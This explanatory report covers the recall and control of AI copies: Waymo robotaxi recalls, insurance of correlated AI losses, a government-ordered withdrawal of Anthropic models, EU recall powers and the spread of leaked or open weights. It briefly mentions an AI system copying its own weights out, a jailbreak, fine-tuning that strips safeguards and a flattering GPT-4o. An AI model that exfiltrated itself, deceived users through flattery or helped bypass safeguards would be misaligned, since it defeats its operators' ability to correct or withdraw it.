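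Waymo had about 70 remote assistants in Arizona, Michigan and the Philippines, according to The Voice of San Francisco. A team that size can quickly fall behind. Suppose all 70 were working and each request took one minute. If 500 cars each sent a request every ten minutes, 50 requests would arrive each minute and the team would keep up. If the cars sent them every five minutes, 100 would arrive each minute and the queue would at first grow by 30 a minute.

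The city's emergency staff had a similar problem. They called Waymo's hotline for police and firefighters 31 times, and one caller spent 53 minutes on hold.

Stanford's Center for Internet and Society noted that some robotaxis were also blocking other robotaxis. It suggested that such blockages are hard to clear if the software and the remote assistants treat every car as independent.

Waiting for advice makes sense for one uncertain car, but it caused trouble when hundreds of cars followed the same rule during the same power cut and one team had to answer them all. Cars with different software would also have stalled if they had relied on that team in the same way. Waymo's school-bus defect, by contrast, was a fault in the driving software itself. After the power cut, Waymo set up an alert for sudden surges in requests and a way to tell its cars that an area has lost power, so that they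 ask for help less often.

### Why shared software can also be safer

Copies with the same fault can fail at different times because they meet different situations. Suppose that all 4,000 cars in a fleet misread a rare road sign, and that each car passes such a sign on one day in a thousand. If those days vary from car to car, about four cars fail each day. Failures are highly correlated only if something triggers the fault in many copies at once, such as a power cut, an update, a particular date or an attacker who has discovered the weakness.

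Identical copies also need much less testing. To be 95% confident that a car fails on fewer than one trip in a thousand, a tester needs about 3,000 trips without a failure. If the cars and software are identical, those trips count for the whole fleet. For 4,000 human drivers, each with different habits, the tester would need 3,000 trips per driver, or 12 million. However, the result applies only to conditions like those in the test, and only to what the tester measures, as OpenAI found with GPT-4o.

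A single correction can also reach every copy. OpenAI replaced the flattering model for all its users in about a day, and no employer could retrain thousands of people that fast. But a correction works only if the machines can still receive it. In July 2024 the security company CrowdStrike withdrew a faulty update after 78 minutes, but by then about 8.5 million Windows computers had crashed. Many could no longer start normally, so technicians had to repair them by hand.

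The operator sees common faults early, and the same fix works for every car. For these faults, the advantages of sharing a program probably outweigh the danger. The case for sharing is weaker for a rare fault that stops the whole fleet at once, since the operator may get no warning before it happens.

### Why correlated losses are hard to insure

Insurers rely on most customers not making a claim in any given year. Suppose each customer has a 1% chance of making a claim.

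| | 10,000 customers | 1 million customers |
|---|---|---|
| Expected claims | 100 | 10,000 |
| Standard deviation, independent claims | 10 | 100 |
| Standard deviation, correlation of 0.1 | 315 | 31,500 |

With 10,000 independent customers, an insurer that collects enough to pay 130 claims will almost always be able to pay. With a million, the standard deviation of the number of claims is only 1% of the expected number, so the insurer needs to charge each customer only slightly more than the average cost. If the correlation between customers' claims is 0.1, the standard deviation is about three times the expected number in both cases, so signing up more customers no longer makes the business safer.

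Insurers cover some correlated losses, such as hurricane damage. They spread the risk by selling policies in many regions and buying insurance of their own from reinsurers. A storm in Florida doesn't damage houses in Japan, but a faulty model could harm customers in both places on the same day. Insurers also have more than a century of storm records but very little experience of AI claims.

Kevin Kalinich, a managing director at the insurance broker Aon, said the industry could handle one loss of $400 million but not 1,000 or 10,000 correlated claims, according to The Decoder. The insurer Chubb likewise warns in a guide for clients that AI can repeat an error across many transactions, which could make losses "more correlated and systemic".

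### Insurers exclude AI

In late 2025 three large American insurers, AIG, WR Berkley and Great American, asked regulators for permission to exclude AI-related claims from company policies. Tom's Hardware's *Major insurers move to avoid liability for AI lawsuits* reports that concern about correlated losses was one of the reasons. According to The Decoder, WR Berkley's exclusion would apply to any claim resulting from the use of AI in any form. Insurers that receive permission can still choose not to use an exclusion.

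The lawsuits that insurers cited, by contrast, each involved a single customer or company. Wolf River Electric, an American solar company, sued Google for at least $110 million over false statements in an AI-generated summary, and Air Canada had to honour a discount that its chatbot had invented. These cases show that AI can cause expensive claims, but not yet that thousands of claims will arrive at once.

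In January 2026 ISO, an organisation that drafts standard wording for insurance policies, began to offer forms that almost any American insurer can use to exclude generative AI from general liability cover (Recamara, 2026, *AI exclusions are spreading through commercial policies*). General liability is the basic policy that pays when a business injures someone or damages their property. By September thousands of policies included the exclusion (Rosanes, 2026, *ISO's generative AI exclusion is already on thousands of CGL policies*). Lucas (2026), in *Why your clients probably aren't covered for AI*, reports that exclusions are also spreading through professional liability policies, which cover mistakes in a company's services, and that most customers haven't checked whether they still have cover.

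Many other policies don't mention AI. *Think-tank warns brokers against assuming AI is covered* (Rosanes, 2026) describes a report which found that most insurers did not address it, so customers and insurers may dispute claims. John Doyle, head of the insurance broker Marsh, warned that a broad exclusion could also create "real confusion and uncertainty" (Saini, 2026, *Broad AI Exclusions in Insurance Policies Could Create Uncertainty, Marsh CEO Says*).

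Lyons (2026), in *Arising Out of AI?*, expects legal fights over the new wording and points out that businesses already use AI to draft marketing material and screen job applicants. If an employee writes a false advertisement with a chatbot's help and the company publishes it, the insurer could blame the AI while the company blames the employee.

### New policies and a first estimate of losses

Some insurers see an opportunity in this gap. The German reinsurer Munich Re has insured the performance of AI systems since 2018. In 2025 the Canadian company Armilla launched a policy, backed by insurers at Lloyd's of London, that pays if an AI system performs worse than it did in an initial assessment. Testudo also specializes in AI liability.

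Policies like these work best when customers' systems fail independently. If a hundred customers have built their chatbots on one hosted model, a bad update to that model could make all the chatbots perform worse in the same week. An insurer can limit this risk by capping what it pays for any one event, or by capping the number of customers it insures who depend on the same model.

The CrowdStrike failure, though not an AI failure, gives some idea of how large the losses can be. Parametrix, a company that insures businesses against cloud outages, estimated the direct loss to the 500 largest American companies, excluding Microsoft, at $5.4 billion, of which insurance would cover no more than 10% to 20%. CyberCube, which models cyber risks for insurers, put the worldwide insured loss at between $400 million and $1.5 billion. Both firms published their estimates within days of the failure, so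 neither figure is a total of claims paid.

The industry could afford even the highest of these figures, partly because many policies pay for lost business only after a computer system has been down for a set number of hours, and only up to a limit. Insurers can use such terms to control correlated losses without excluding them, but their customers then bear most of the cost.

*The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, recommends that Congress prepare a federal backstop for correlated AI losses too large for private insurers, modelled on the Price-Anderson Act of 1957. Under that law, the operator of a nuclear power station buys private insurance, and if an accident costs more than the policy covers, the operators of all the other American reactors contribute too. The law also limits the total the industry has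 to pay.

The arrangement is harder to apply to AI. The United States has fewer than 100 working reactors, and a regulator inspects each one, while nobody has a list of everyone who runs a copy of an open-weight model. A government guarantee could also make developers less careful, since they would not bear the full cost of a disaster. To address this, CSIS also recommends that governments license independent organisations to check AI systems against common standards, which would give insurers better information about the risks they take on.

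## Updating and withdrawing copies the operator controls

OpenAI could replace the flattering version of GPT-4o in about a day because the weights were on its own servers. Updating cars and household devices takes more work, and the result depends heavily on who owns them.

### How an update reaches each copy

The provider of a hosted model can update it just by loading new weights onto its servers, usually in stages. If the provider has kept the old weights, it can switch back the same way. It can withdraw a model by setting the servers to refuse requests from particular accounts or from everyone. Customers don't have to install anything, and they usually can't refuse the change. An update can cause trouble for a business that has written its instructions to the model to suit the old version, so providers often keep several versions running for a while.

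The operator of a fleet has to install the new file on every vehicle. In a typical over-the-air update, the vehicle downloads the file in the background, checks its digital signature (a code that only someone with the company's secret key can produce), and installs it while parked. Many devices have room for two versions, so they can restart with the old one if the new one fails. The operator needs a network connection to each vehicle, a time when it can take the vehicle off the road, and a record of which version each one runs. It also has to protect the secret key, because anyone who stole it could send other software to the whole fleet.

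An operator can also restrict what its vehicles do without changing the driving software, for example by removing a road from their maps or keeping them parked in heavy rain. This is often the quickest response to a fault, since nobody has to find the cause first.

When a device belongs to a customer, the manufacturer may need the owner's permission to install an update. The owner may ignore the request, keep the device somewhere with no signal, or have a model too old to run the new version. Updates also end if the manufacturer goes out of business or stops supporting the product.

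### How many cars get repaired

In the United States, a manufacturer that finds a safety defect in its vehicles must report it to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) and offer a free remedy. The law calls this a recall even if the remedy is a download. The manufacturer must normally notify owners by first-class post within 60 days. If the fault is mechanical, each owner then has to take the car to a workshop.

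NHTSA's *Report on Vehicle Safety Recall Completion Rates* (2025) gives the formula the agency uses to measure the result:

completion rate = vehicles remedied / (vehicles recalled − vehicles exported, stolen, scrapped or otherwise unavailable).

For example, if a recall covers 100,000 cars but 5,000 of them no longer exist or have left the country, and workshops repair 62,700, the rate is 62,700/95,000, or 66%. NHTSA usually takes the figure from the manufacturer's fifth quarterly report, more than a year after the remedy becomes available.

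The table adds figures from NHTSA's *2025 Annual Report Safety Recalls* (2026) and NHTSA's *Improving Vehicle Safety Recall Completion Rates* (2026).

| Vehicle recalls | Completion rate |
|---|---|
| Begun in 2021, average | 61.5% |
| Begun in 2024, average | 73.4% |
| Begun in 2012–2022, with larger recalls counting for more | 65.8% |
| Vehicles up to three years old | about 87% |
| Remedy available within 60 days | about 80% |
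| Remedy available only after a year | about 50% |

Many recall letters never reach the right person. One manufacturer found that about 45% of owners with unrepaired cars might not have been receiving its notices. In older recalls, the owner or address changes for up to 30% of unrepaired vehicles each year. Recalls work better for newer cars, partly because these cars go back to the dealer for servicing and the dealer knows how to contact the buyer.

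Manufacturers now fix many defects with over-the-air software updates, though these can't replace a cracked part. In 2025, recalls remedied at least partly this way covered 4.4 million vehicles, about 15% of the 29.3 million in all vehicle recalls that year. NHTSA gives no separate completion rate for these recalls. The fair comparison for such a rate would be the 87% completion rate for new cars, not the overall average, because cars that can install updates over the air tend to be new.

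The effect of a remote update can still depend on the owner, as it did in Tesla's December 2023 recall of about two million cars. The company sent an over-the-air update meant to keep drivers attentive while using Autopilot, its driver-assistance system. The following April, NHTSA began examining whether the remedy was adequate. The agency noted that owners had to opt in to part of it and that drivers could easily reverse that part.

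### Waymo's school-bus recall

Waymo owns its robotaxis, so it doesn't have to persuade other owners to accept an update. In December 2025 it recalled 3,067 of them for driving past stopped school buses. American drivers generally have to stop while a school bus has its red lights flashing and stop arm out, because children may be crossing the road.

According to Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), the defect appeared when a new feature affected an old one. The software had long been designed to keep cars from blocking priority vehicles, such as buses. In August 2025, a new release changed how the software predicted what other road users would do. After that, a car that had stopped correctly for a school bus sometimes calculated that it was blocking the bus and drove on while the bus's lights were still flashing.

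| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 20 August 2025 | Date of the release with the defect, which reached most of the fleet in mid-September |
| 22 September | First known incident |
| October | Engineers find the cause and write a correction |
| 30 October | A safety committee decides not to wait for the next regular release |
| 5–17 November | Waymo installs the correction in all affected vehicles |
| 2 December | Waymo's Safety Board decides on a recall |
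| 10 December | Waymo files the recall with NHTSA |

Waymo finished the repairs 23 days before it filed the recall, and told NHTSA that there was no need to notify owners or dealers. By contrast, when cars must go to a workshop for repair, a third of them may still have the defect more than a year after the recall.

The process still took 56 days from the first known incident to the last repair, and distribution accounted for only 12 of them. Most of the time went to noticing the pattern, finding its cause, and writing and testing the fix. A faster network would not have shortened those steps. Waymo knew of 12 traffic citations linked to the defect, but no collisions.

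### Violations after the fix

The school district in Austin, Texas, counted 19 times that autumn when a Waymo car illegally passed one of its buses. It asked the company to keep its cars off the road while children were travelling to and from school. In an email, *School Bus Follow Up Austin* (Topka, 2025), NHTSA's head of defect investigations asked Waymo whether it would do so and whether it planned a recall. Waymo refused to suspend the service. *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (Axios, 2025) reports that the company considered its corrected software better than human drivers in these situations.

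Five of the 19 violations came after Waymo wrote to the district on 5 November about its software updates, according to Transport Topics' *3,000 Waymo Taxis Recalled After School Bus Passing Problems*. These five are weak evidence that the correction failed, because Waymo began installing it that day and didn't reach every car until 17 November, so some of them may have involved cars that still had the old software.

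Later incidents are harder to dismiss. The district reported another incident on 1 December, according to CBT News' *Waymo issues software recall after 19 illegal school-bus passings in Texas*. Two more followed in January, and Audacy reports another on 25 March 2026.

*Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a preliminary account by the National Transportation Safety Board, describes how an empty Waymo car stopped on 12 January for a bus that was picking up children. The car sent a remote assistant in Michigan the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" The assistant answered "No", and the car drove past the bus while its stop arms were still out. Five other vehicles also passed the bus, and nobody was hurt.

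The November correction stopped cars from treating themselves as an obstacle to the bus. It could not prevent the January violation, which began with a person's wrong answer. A correction can therefore remove the original cause of a dangerous behaviour while the behaviour continues for another reason. Waymo could have prevented the January violation by training its assistants better, or by not letting a single answer overrule what the car's cameras detected.

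In November 2026 NHTSA opened a recall query covering 2,895 vehicles to examine whether a remedy was adequate. Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026) reports that most of the incidents the agency had identified happened after Waymo completed the update.

That doesn't prove that the correction failed, because most of the fleet had run the defective release for only about eight weeks, while the period afterwards was much longer. If a fleet had three violations a week for eight weeks before a correction and one a week for 26 weeks after it, 26 of the 50 violations would come after the correction, even though the weekly rate had fallen by two-thirds. To judge the remedy, NHTSA needs to know how many stopped school buses the cars encountered in each period.

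The public can't do this calculation because NHTSA treats the total number of incidents as confidential, according to Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026). The blog also quotes Waymo's reply that it has received no citations since March. If so, later changes may have worked where the first correction did not, although violations lead to citations only if somebody notices and reports them.

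### Floods and freeways

Waymo filed four more recalls in 2026.

| Filed | Defect | Vehicles | Remedy at the time of filing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 May | Cars may slow down but not stop for deep floodwater on faster roads | 3,791 | Restrictions in place; final remedy unfinished |
| 17 June | Cars may enter freeway construction zones at speed | 3,871 | Software update under way |
| 19 November | Cars may enter closed freeway lanes and keep driving | 4,488 | No freeway driving; final remedy unfinished |
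| 19 November | Cars may not stay stopped for police hand signals | 4,488 | Update complete since 6 November |

The flood recall began on 20 April, when an empty car detected water on a road with a 40 mph limit and drove into it at reduced speed. The same day, Waymo changed its maps and weather rules to keep the whole fleet away from places where this was likely, according to Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026). The cars still had the defect but were less likely to encounter the conditions that exposed it. NHTSA told the company to file an amended report describing the final remedy.

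The freeway problem shows that it can be hard to tell whether a fix works. Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) lists six incidents in Phoenix, one on 11 April and five on 19 April, in which cars drove past signs for closed ramps into construction zones. The company restricted freeway driving, improved the cars' information about planned closures, and then lifted the restriction. On 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between traffic cones into lanes where people were working. The cars had either failed to recognise the construction zone or prioritised avoiding other hazards.

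Waymo restricted freeway driving again and wrote new software, which it installed between 16 and 29 June. The update helped cars recognise construction zones, gave those zones higher priority, and made cars slow down if they might be inside one. Waymo began to resume freeway service on 25 June, four days before the last vehicle received the update.

Eight more incidents occurred in closed freeway lanes between 1 October and 6 November, and another three on 9 November (Rivers, 2026, *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*). In one, a car tried to overtake police who were slowing traffic with a rolling roadblock, and briefly drove on the shoulder. Waymo reported no collisions or injuries from these incidents.

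California's Department of Motor Vehicles then banned Waymo from the state's freeways, calling its driverless cars there "an imminent hazard to public safety". Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026) reports that the company stopped using freeways across the country a few days later and was still working on a remedy.

The June update did not keep the cars out of closed lanes, though it may have helped a little. There were 13 incidents in the 38 days from 11 April to 18 May, and 11 in the 40 days from 1 October to 9 November. Adjusted for the growth of the fleet, the rate fell from about 3.4 to 2.5 incidents per thousand cars. But Waymo had restricted freeway driving for part of the earlier period, the counts in the two recalls may not cover quite the same kind of event, and a difference this small could easily be due to chance.

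Waymo could not have learned quickly from ordinary driving whether the update had worked. All 13 incidents in the 38 days happened on just three days, because several identical cars met the same construction site and made the same mistake. If the update had changed nothing and such days kept coming at random at the same rate, there would still be about a 50% chance of nine days without an incident. That chance would not fall to 5% until about 38 days had passed. Nine days without an incident would be stronger evidence if the incidents had happened independently, at an average of about one every three days.

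Tests in simulation can reduce the wait, and Waymo can replay the exact situations that went wrong, but the next construction site will have its cones and signs in different places. The second November recall may be more successful. It followed a collision in which a car obeyed a police officer's directions until something briefly hid the officer from view. The update reached the fleet 13 days before Waymo filed the recall, but it is not yet clear how cars will respond the next time an officer is hidden from view.

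Restricting the fleet is cruder but easier to verify, because cars kept off freeways can't enter closed freeway lanes. But it makes the service worse, since passengers have longer journeys and each car gives fewer rides.

### The withdrawal of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5

The largest withdrawal of a hosted model so far followed a US government order, not a faulty update. Anthropic received the order, which concerned its two newest models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, at 5:21 p.m. Eastern time on 12 June 2026. That evening it announced that it was disabling both models for every customer. Its older models stayed available.

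Fortune (2026) reported that the Commerce Department issued the order under export controls, the laws that limit which goods and technologies companies may supply to foreigners. The order required Anthropic to suspend access for all foreign nationals, including those living in the United States and the company's own foreign employees. US export rules often treat giving controlled technology to a foreigner inside the country as an export to that person's home country.

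CADE Project's *Anthropic disables Fable 5 and Mythos 5 after US order* points out that Americans could lawfully have kept using the models under the government's order, but Anthropic had no quick way to tell which users were American. An internet address gives a rough idea of where someone is, and a payment card may show where they bank, but neither establishes citizenship. A company account may also serve thousands of employees of many nationalities. Checking passports would have taken far longer than an evening, so the company argued that disabling the models for all users was the only way to comply.

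Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says that the letter cited national security but gave no details. Anthropic, which opposed the decision, understood that the government had learned of a jailbreak (a way of phrasing requests that gets around a model's safeguards) and that it feared people could use Fable 5 to find weaknesses in software.

Anthropic reviewed a demonstration and concluded that the danger was small. The technique was essentially to ask the model to read some code and fix its flaws. It revealed a few minor, already known weaknesses that other public models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could find without a jailbreak. The company objected to "recalling a commercial model deployed to hundreds of millions of people" on that basis, and argued that the same standard would stop almost all new releases by leading developers. It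 accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe models, but through a transparent process set out in law.

There is a reasonable case for acting first and investigating later, because a provider can restore a hosted model within hours, while nobody can undo a successful attack on a hospital or a power grid. That case depends on the withdrawn model offering attackers something they can't get elsewhere, which Anthropic denied. An order based on nationality also fits the stated danger poorly, since an American criminal could use the same jailbreak. It makes more sense if the main worry was foreign governments.

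Access returned on 1 July, after 19 days, according to Lawfare's October 2026 article *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System*. Anthropic had apologised for the disruption but gave no estimate of what it would cost customers.

The disruption would have varied greatly among customers. Someone who used Fable 5 to draft emails could switch to an older Claude model at once. A company that used it to process 10,000 insurance documents a day had to choose between a backlog of 190,000 documents by 1 July and moving to another model over a weekend. A different model may need new instructions and tests, and an agent built around Fable 5's abilities might not work on a weaker one. Customers could not keep running Fable 5 themselves because they had no copy of the weights.

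The law firm Greenberg Traurig's client note, *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, calls the order an escalation in the use of export controls. It advises AI developers and their customers to consider whether they need controls based on users' nationality. If Anthropic had already known which users were American, it could have kept the service running for them. But hundreds of millions of people would have to prove their citizenship before using a chatbot, and the records would be a valuable target for thieves.

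A customer can also protect itself by arranging in advance to use a second provider. This helps only if the second model is good enough and the same order doesn't cover it too.

### Recall powers under the EU's AI Act

Article 3 of the European Union's AI Act, which became law in 2024, distinguishes withdrawal from recall. Withdrawal prevents an AI system that is still in the supply chain from reaching the market. Recall means getting back, taking out of service or disabling a system that deployers already have. The provider of a hosted model can do both by changing the same servers.

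Article 20 covers high-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants or assesses borrowers. If a provider has reason to think its system breaks the Act's rules, it must immediately correct, withdraw, disable or recall it, as appropriate. It must also tell the distributors and, where applicable, the deployers. If the system endangers people's health, safety or fundamental rights, the provider must investigate the causes and inform the authorities.

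Article 93 covers general-purpose models such as Claude and GPT, which can do many different tasks. It allows the European Commission to request that a provider restrict, withdraw or recall such a model where this is "necessary and appropriate". The Commission can instead request measures to reduce a risk, if an evaluation has raised serious and well-supported concerns about harm on a European scale. It may first hold a structured dialogue with the provider, and can accept binding commitments in place of further action. A provider that ignores a request can be fined up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

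These provisions have different starting dates.

| Provision | Applies from |
|---|---|
| Article 3, definitions | 2 February 2025 |
| Article 93, the Commission's powers over general-purpose models | 2 August 2026 |
| Article 20, most high-risk systems used on their own | 2 December 2027, postponed from 2 August 2026 |
| Article 20, high-risk systems built into regulated products | 2 August 2028, postponed from 2 August 2027 |

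The last two rows reflect the delay that the European Parliament and the EU's member states agreed to in 2026. Under that timetable, the Commission can already seek the recall of a model like Fable 5, but Article 20 doesn't yet require a company that sells recruitment software to recall a faulty version. Other laws may still require the company to act. Robotaxis fall largely outside these rules because the Act leaves motor vehicle safety mainly to the EU's separate vehicle approval system.

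An order under Article 93 would probably be easier to carry out than the American one, because it would concern the European market, and a provider can exclude most users there by location and billing address without asking anyone's nationality. Some people would get around the block with software that disguises their location.

The Commission can make the same request to a company that has published its weights, but that company could only take down its own download page and stop serving the model.

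## Copies that nobody can recall

Moonshot AI could take down Kimi K3's download page in minutes, but everyone who has already downloaded the weights would still have them. Their copies would work as before, because running them requires no contact with Moonshot AI.

### How weights leave a developer's control

Most weights leave in an open release, when the developer publishes them on a site such as Hugging Face.

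A leak often starts with someone who had permission to hold the file. In January 2024 an employee of one of Mistral's early customers posted a compressed version of a model that Mistral had not released to the public. Mistral's chief executive, Arthur Mensch, confirmed the leak, but the company had no way to get the copies back.

Someone who steals a model's weights may break into the developer's servers or already work for the company. Copying leaves the original in place, so the developer may not notice the theft for months. An AI system that copied its own weights to outside computers would create the same problem.

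### Why one surviving copy is enough

Suppose that 10,000 people and companies hold a model's weights. The developer asks them all to delete the file, and each does so with a probability of 99.9%. If they act independently, the chance that no copy survives is

0.999<sup>10,000</sup> ≈ 0.000045,

or about 0.005%. On average, ten copies survive. The table gives the same chance for other numbers of holders.

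| Holders | Each deletes with probability 99% | 99.9% | 99.99% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 37% | 90% | 99% |
| 1,000 | 0.004% | 37% | 90% |
| 10,000 | practically zero | 0.005% | 37% |
| 100,000 | practically zero | practically zero | 0.005% |

For an even chance of eliminating all 10,000 copies, each holder would have to delete the file with a probability of 99.993%.

A car recall can succeed with a far lower completion rate. Repairing 73% of the recalled cars, about the US average for recalls begun in 2024, removes roughly 73% of the danger, because the unrepaired cars can't multiply. Ten surviving copies of a model can grow back to 10,000 in ten rounds of doubling, which would take a little over two hours for a trillion-parameter file on the fast connections described earlier.

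The chance of a complete recall is usually lower than the formula's estimate. People who plan to misuse a model have the most reason to keep it, and a single holder determined to keep it makes a complete recall impossible. The developer also has no full list of holders and can't check whether someone who deleted the file kept a backup.

A partial recall may still be worth trying. If a model's main danger is that thousands of people use it to write spam, removing it from the popular sites could prevent much of the harm, because many spammers won't look elsewhere. But if the danger is that one skilled group could use it to cause a disaster, removing even 99.9% of the copies may achieve very little.

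### The LLaMA leak of 2023

Meta announced its first LLaMA models on 24 February 2023 and gave the weights only to researchers who applied. A week later, someone posted a BitTorrent link to the weights on 4chan, an anonymous message board. People who download a file through BitTorrent also send pieces of it to one another, so Meta couldn't stop the distribution by shutting down one server.

Meta sent a copyright notice to GitHub, a site for sharing code, and GitHub took down a program that made the weights easier to download. The takedown did not affect the copies people already had.

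On 10 March, Georgi Gerganov released llama.cpp, a program that could run the smallest LLaMA model on an Apple laptop. It stored the model's 7 billion weights at about 4 bits each, so they took up around 4 gigabytes. Three days later, Stanford researchers who had obtained the same model legitimately announced Alpaca, a version they had spent less than $600 training to follow instructions. Stanford soon closed its public demonstration of Alpaca, but others could still repeat the work using the published data and code.

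In July 2023, Meta publicly released the weights of the next version, Llama 2. That year's LLaMA models were far weaker than today's, and nobody has traced a major disaster to the leak. The leak is better evidence of how quickly copies spread than of how much harm a stronger model would do.

### Compressed and modified versions

A hosting site can search for exact copies of a banned file by comparing SHA-256 fingerprints. But changing a single weight produces a different fingerprint, so the search would miss compressed or fine-tuned versions. It would also miss copies on private drives.

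Fine-tuning can change a model's behaviour with very little extra training. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1047 (Wiener)* (2024) cites OpenAI's claim that its models begin to change after 50 to 100 examples, which the committee puts at roughly 200,000 tokens. A leaked and possibly unreliable figure puts GPT-4's training data at 13 trillion tokens, 65 million times as many. People can use the same technique to remove safeguards. The Centre for Future Generations' *Towards European Open Digital Ecosystems* warns that users of open-weight models can do so with minimal effort.

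Modified versions can also become more popular than the original. A week after DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025, Hugging Face's chief executive, Clément Delangue, counted more than 500 models derived from it. Together they had 2.5 million downloads, five times as many as the official version, which implies about 500,000 downloads of R1 itself. One person may download a file many times, but if only one download in 50 gave a new holder a lasting copy, R1 already had 10,000 holders, as many as in the earlier example.

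At least six national AI projects, including those in Denmark, Bulgaria and Poland, have built models wholly or partly on Mistral's weights, according to *Open Weights and Sovereign AI* by consensusdrift. If Mistral found a dangerous fault in those weights, it could publish a correction, but each project would have to decide whether to use it and might need to repeat its own training.

### What governments and companies can still control

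Running a large model takes hardware that is much harder to hide than a file. The table shows how many H100 chips it takes to hold the weights of three open-weight models, excluding the memory used for users' conversations.

| Model | Weights | H100s needed |
|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 1.56 TB | 20 |
| GLM-5.2, one byte per parameter | about 750 GB | 10 |
| Qwen3.6-27B, 8-bit | 31 GB | 1 |

Most users of Kimi K3 therefore rely on a company that runs it for them, and a government could order such companies in its jurisdiction to stop. Truth on the Market's *Open Models, Closed Minds* (2026) argues that firms providing access to models are often best placed to act against misuse. They can close accounts and check for suspicious requests, as the provider of a hosted model does. The International Center for Law & Economics' *You Can’t Export Control the Future* likewise emphasises cloud services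 and identity checks over restrictions on chips.

The smallest of the three models can run on some laptops, where no cloud company sees what it does. Smaller models are also improving, so an ability that needs 20 chips today may need only one in a few years.

Restricting chips limits how many copies of a model someone can run at once. A criminal group might rent 20 H100s for about $60 an hour, at the $3 rate assumed earlier, and run one copy of Kimi K3. Running a thousand copies at once would take 20,000 chips, and the group would struggle to buy or power that many without attracting attention.

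Licences and bans on commercial use work mainly against companies that have something to lose. A bank would probably stop using a model if a regulator told it to. Moonshot AI can identify a large business that breaks the Kimi K3 licence and try to sue it, but it can't do that to an anonymous user.

### Where export controls can work

*How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (Khawam, 2026) begins with the June order that led Anthropic to disable Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Khawam argues that developers lose control of a model once they publish its weights, but that export controls can still work at the right chokepoints. A chokepoint is a stage of supply that only a few companies control, where a government can check what passes through.

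A government can control weights on a developer's own servers by telling that one company what to do with them. This doesn't work for published weights, since anyone who has a copy can supply another. A US rule of January 2025 reflected this difference. It required a licence to export the closed weights of models trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations, but it did not cover open-weight models, according to Perkins Coie's *BIS Publishes Bold New Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Framework*. The rule is now defunct, as AGORA's *AI Diffusion Rule (US BIS)* (2025) notes.

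*The Open-Weight Paradox* criticises the exemption for leaving most open AI development outside export controls meant to slow China's progress. Just Security points out that without the exemption, developers of open models would have to check who their customers were, which would end open access. Removing the exemption would also do little about misuse inside the United States.

Advanced chips are easier to control because few factories can make them, and each chip can be in only one place. Even so, according to another Just Security article, Chinese companies have kept releasing stronger models despite American restrictions, and these models are much harder to contain than physical goods. Chip controls may slow the training of the next model, but they can't affect weights that are already public.

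The US Commerce Department also discussed putting several Chinese AI developers on its Entity List in 2025, which would effectively have barred American companies from using their models without a licence, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic and Nvidia come out against blanket bans on open-weight AI models* (2026). The list mainly restricts what others may supply to a listed company, so its effect on an American who only downloads a free file is less clear.

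China proposed its own export controls on 23 AI technologies on 16 October 2026. They would cover deploying restricted models on servers abroad, but not foreign customers' use of hosted models through websites and apps. The American order in June, by contrast, treated access to a hosted model as an export. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) reports that the Chinese rules would not cover technology already in the public domain, so they would not require published weights to be recalled.

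### Decisions before release

A developer can test a model before publishing its weights, offer it as a hosted service first, or publish only a weaker version. Moonshot AI announced Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026 and released the weights ten days later, so it could still have cancelled the release after the announcement.

Chinese officials also seem to be focusing on this stage. *Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open-Weight Models* (Cheung and Wang, 2026) describes a system in which developers could freely release models with basic abilities, while more advanced models would need a security review and the most sensitive would stay in China. In July, the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, warned in The Wire China that open releases could spread powerful abilities beyond Beijing's control as Chinese models approach the frontier (CNAS, 2026). By 22 October, DeepSeek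 and MiniMax had registered to release models openly and license them abroad, according to *China won't stop its AI from going global* (ChinaTechNews, 2026).

In the United States, a law that required permission to publish weights could be challenged on free-speech grounds under the First Amendment. In *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, Vagle (2026) considers it unclear whether weights are speech but recommends building constitutional protections into any licensing system anyway. A partial precedent comes from the 1990s, when the government required licences to export encryption software. In 1999, an appeals panel ruled two to one in *Bernstein v. United States* that the requirement violated a mathematician's freedom to publish source code. The court later withdrew the opinion to rehear the case and never issued a new one.

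One cautious developer can't keep an ability out of circulation if others release it. If five developers can each build a dangerous model and each has a 90% chance of holding it back, the chance that all five hold back is 59%. The UK's AI Security Institute estimated in July that the cyber abilities of leading open-weight models were four to seven months behind those of the best closed models, according to *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety* (Hedlin, 2026). If that gap holds, keeping a leading model closed gives defenders a few months to prepare before open models catch up.

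### California's shutdown duty

California's legislature passed an AI safety bill, SB 1047, in August 2024. It covered models that took more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations and $100 million to train. Before training such a model, a developer would have needed a way to promptly carry out a "full shutdown". Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill the next month, objecting that it singled out the largest and most expensive models even if companies used them only for low-risk tasks.

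California's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) defines a full shutdown as ceasing to train a model, and stopping the model and its derivatives if the developer controls them. Derivatives include exact copies and lightly fine-tuned versions. An earlier draft referred to copies in the custody, control or possession of "a person". In *SB 1047 Is Weakened*, the blogger thezvi describes how lawmakers narrowed this to developers and operators of large computing clusters. The blogger believed the bill had never been meant to make developers responsible for shutting down other people's copies.

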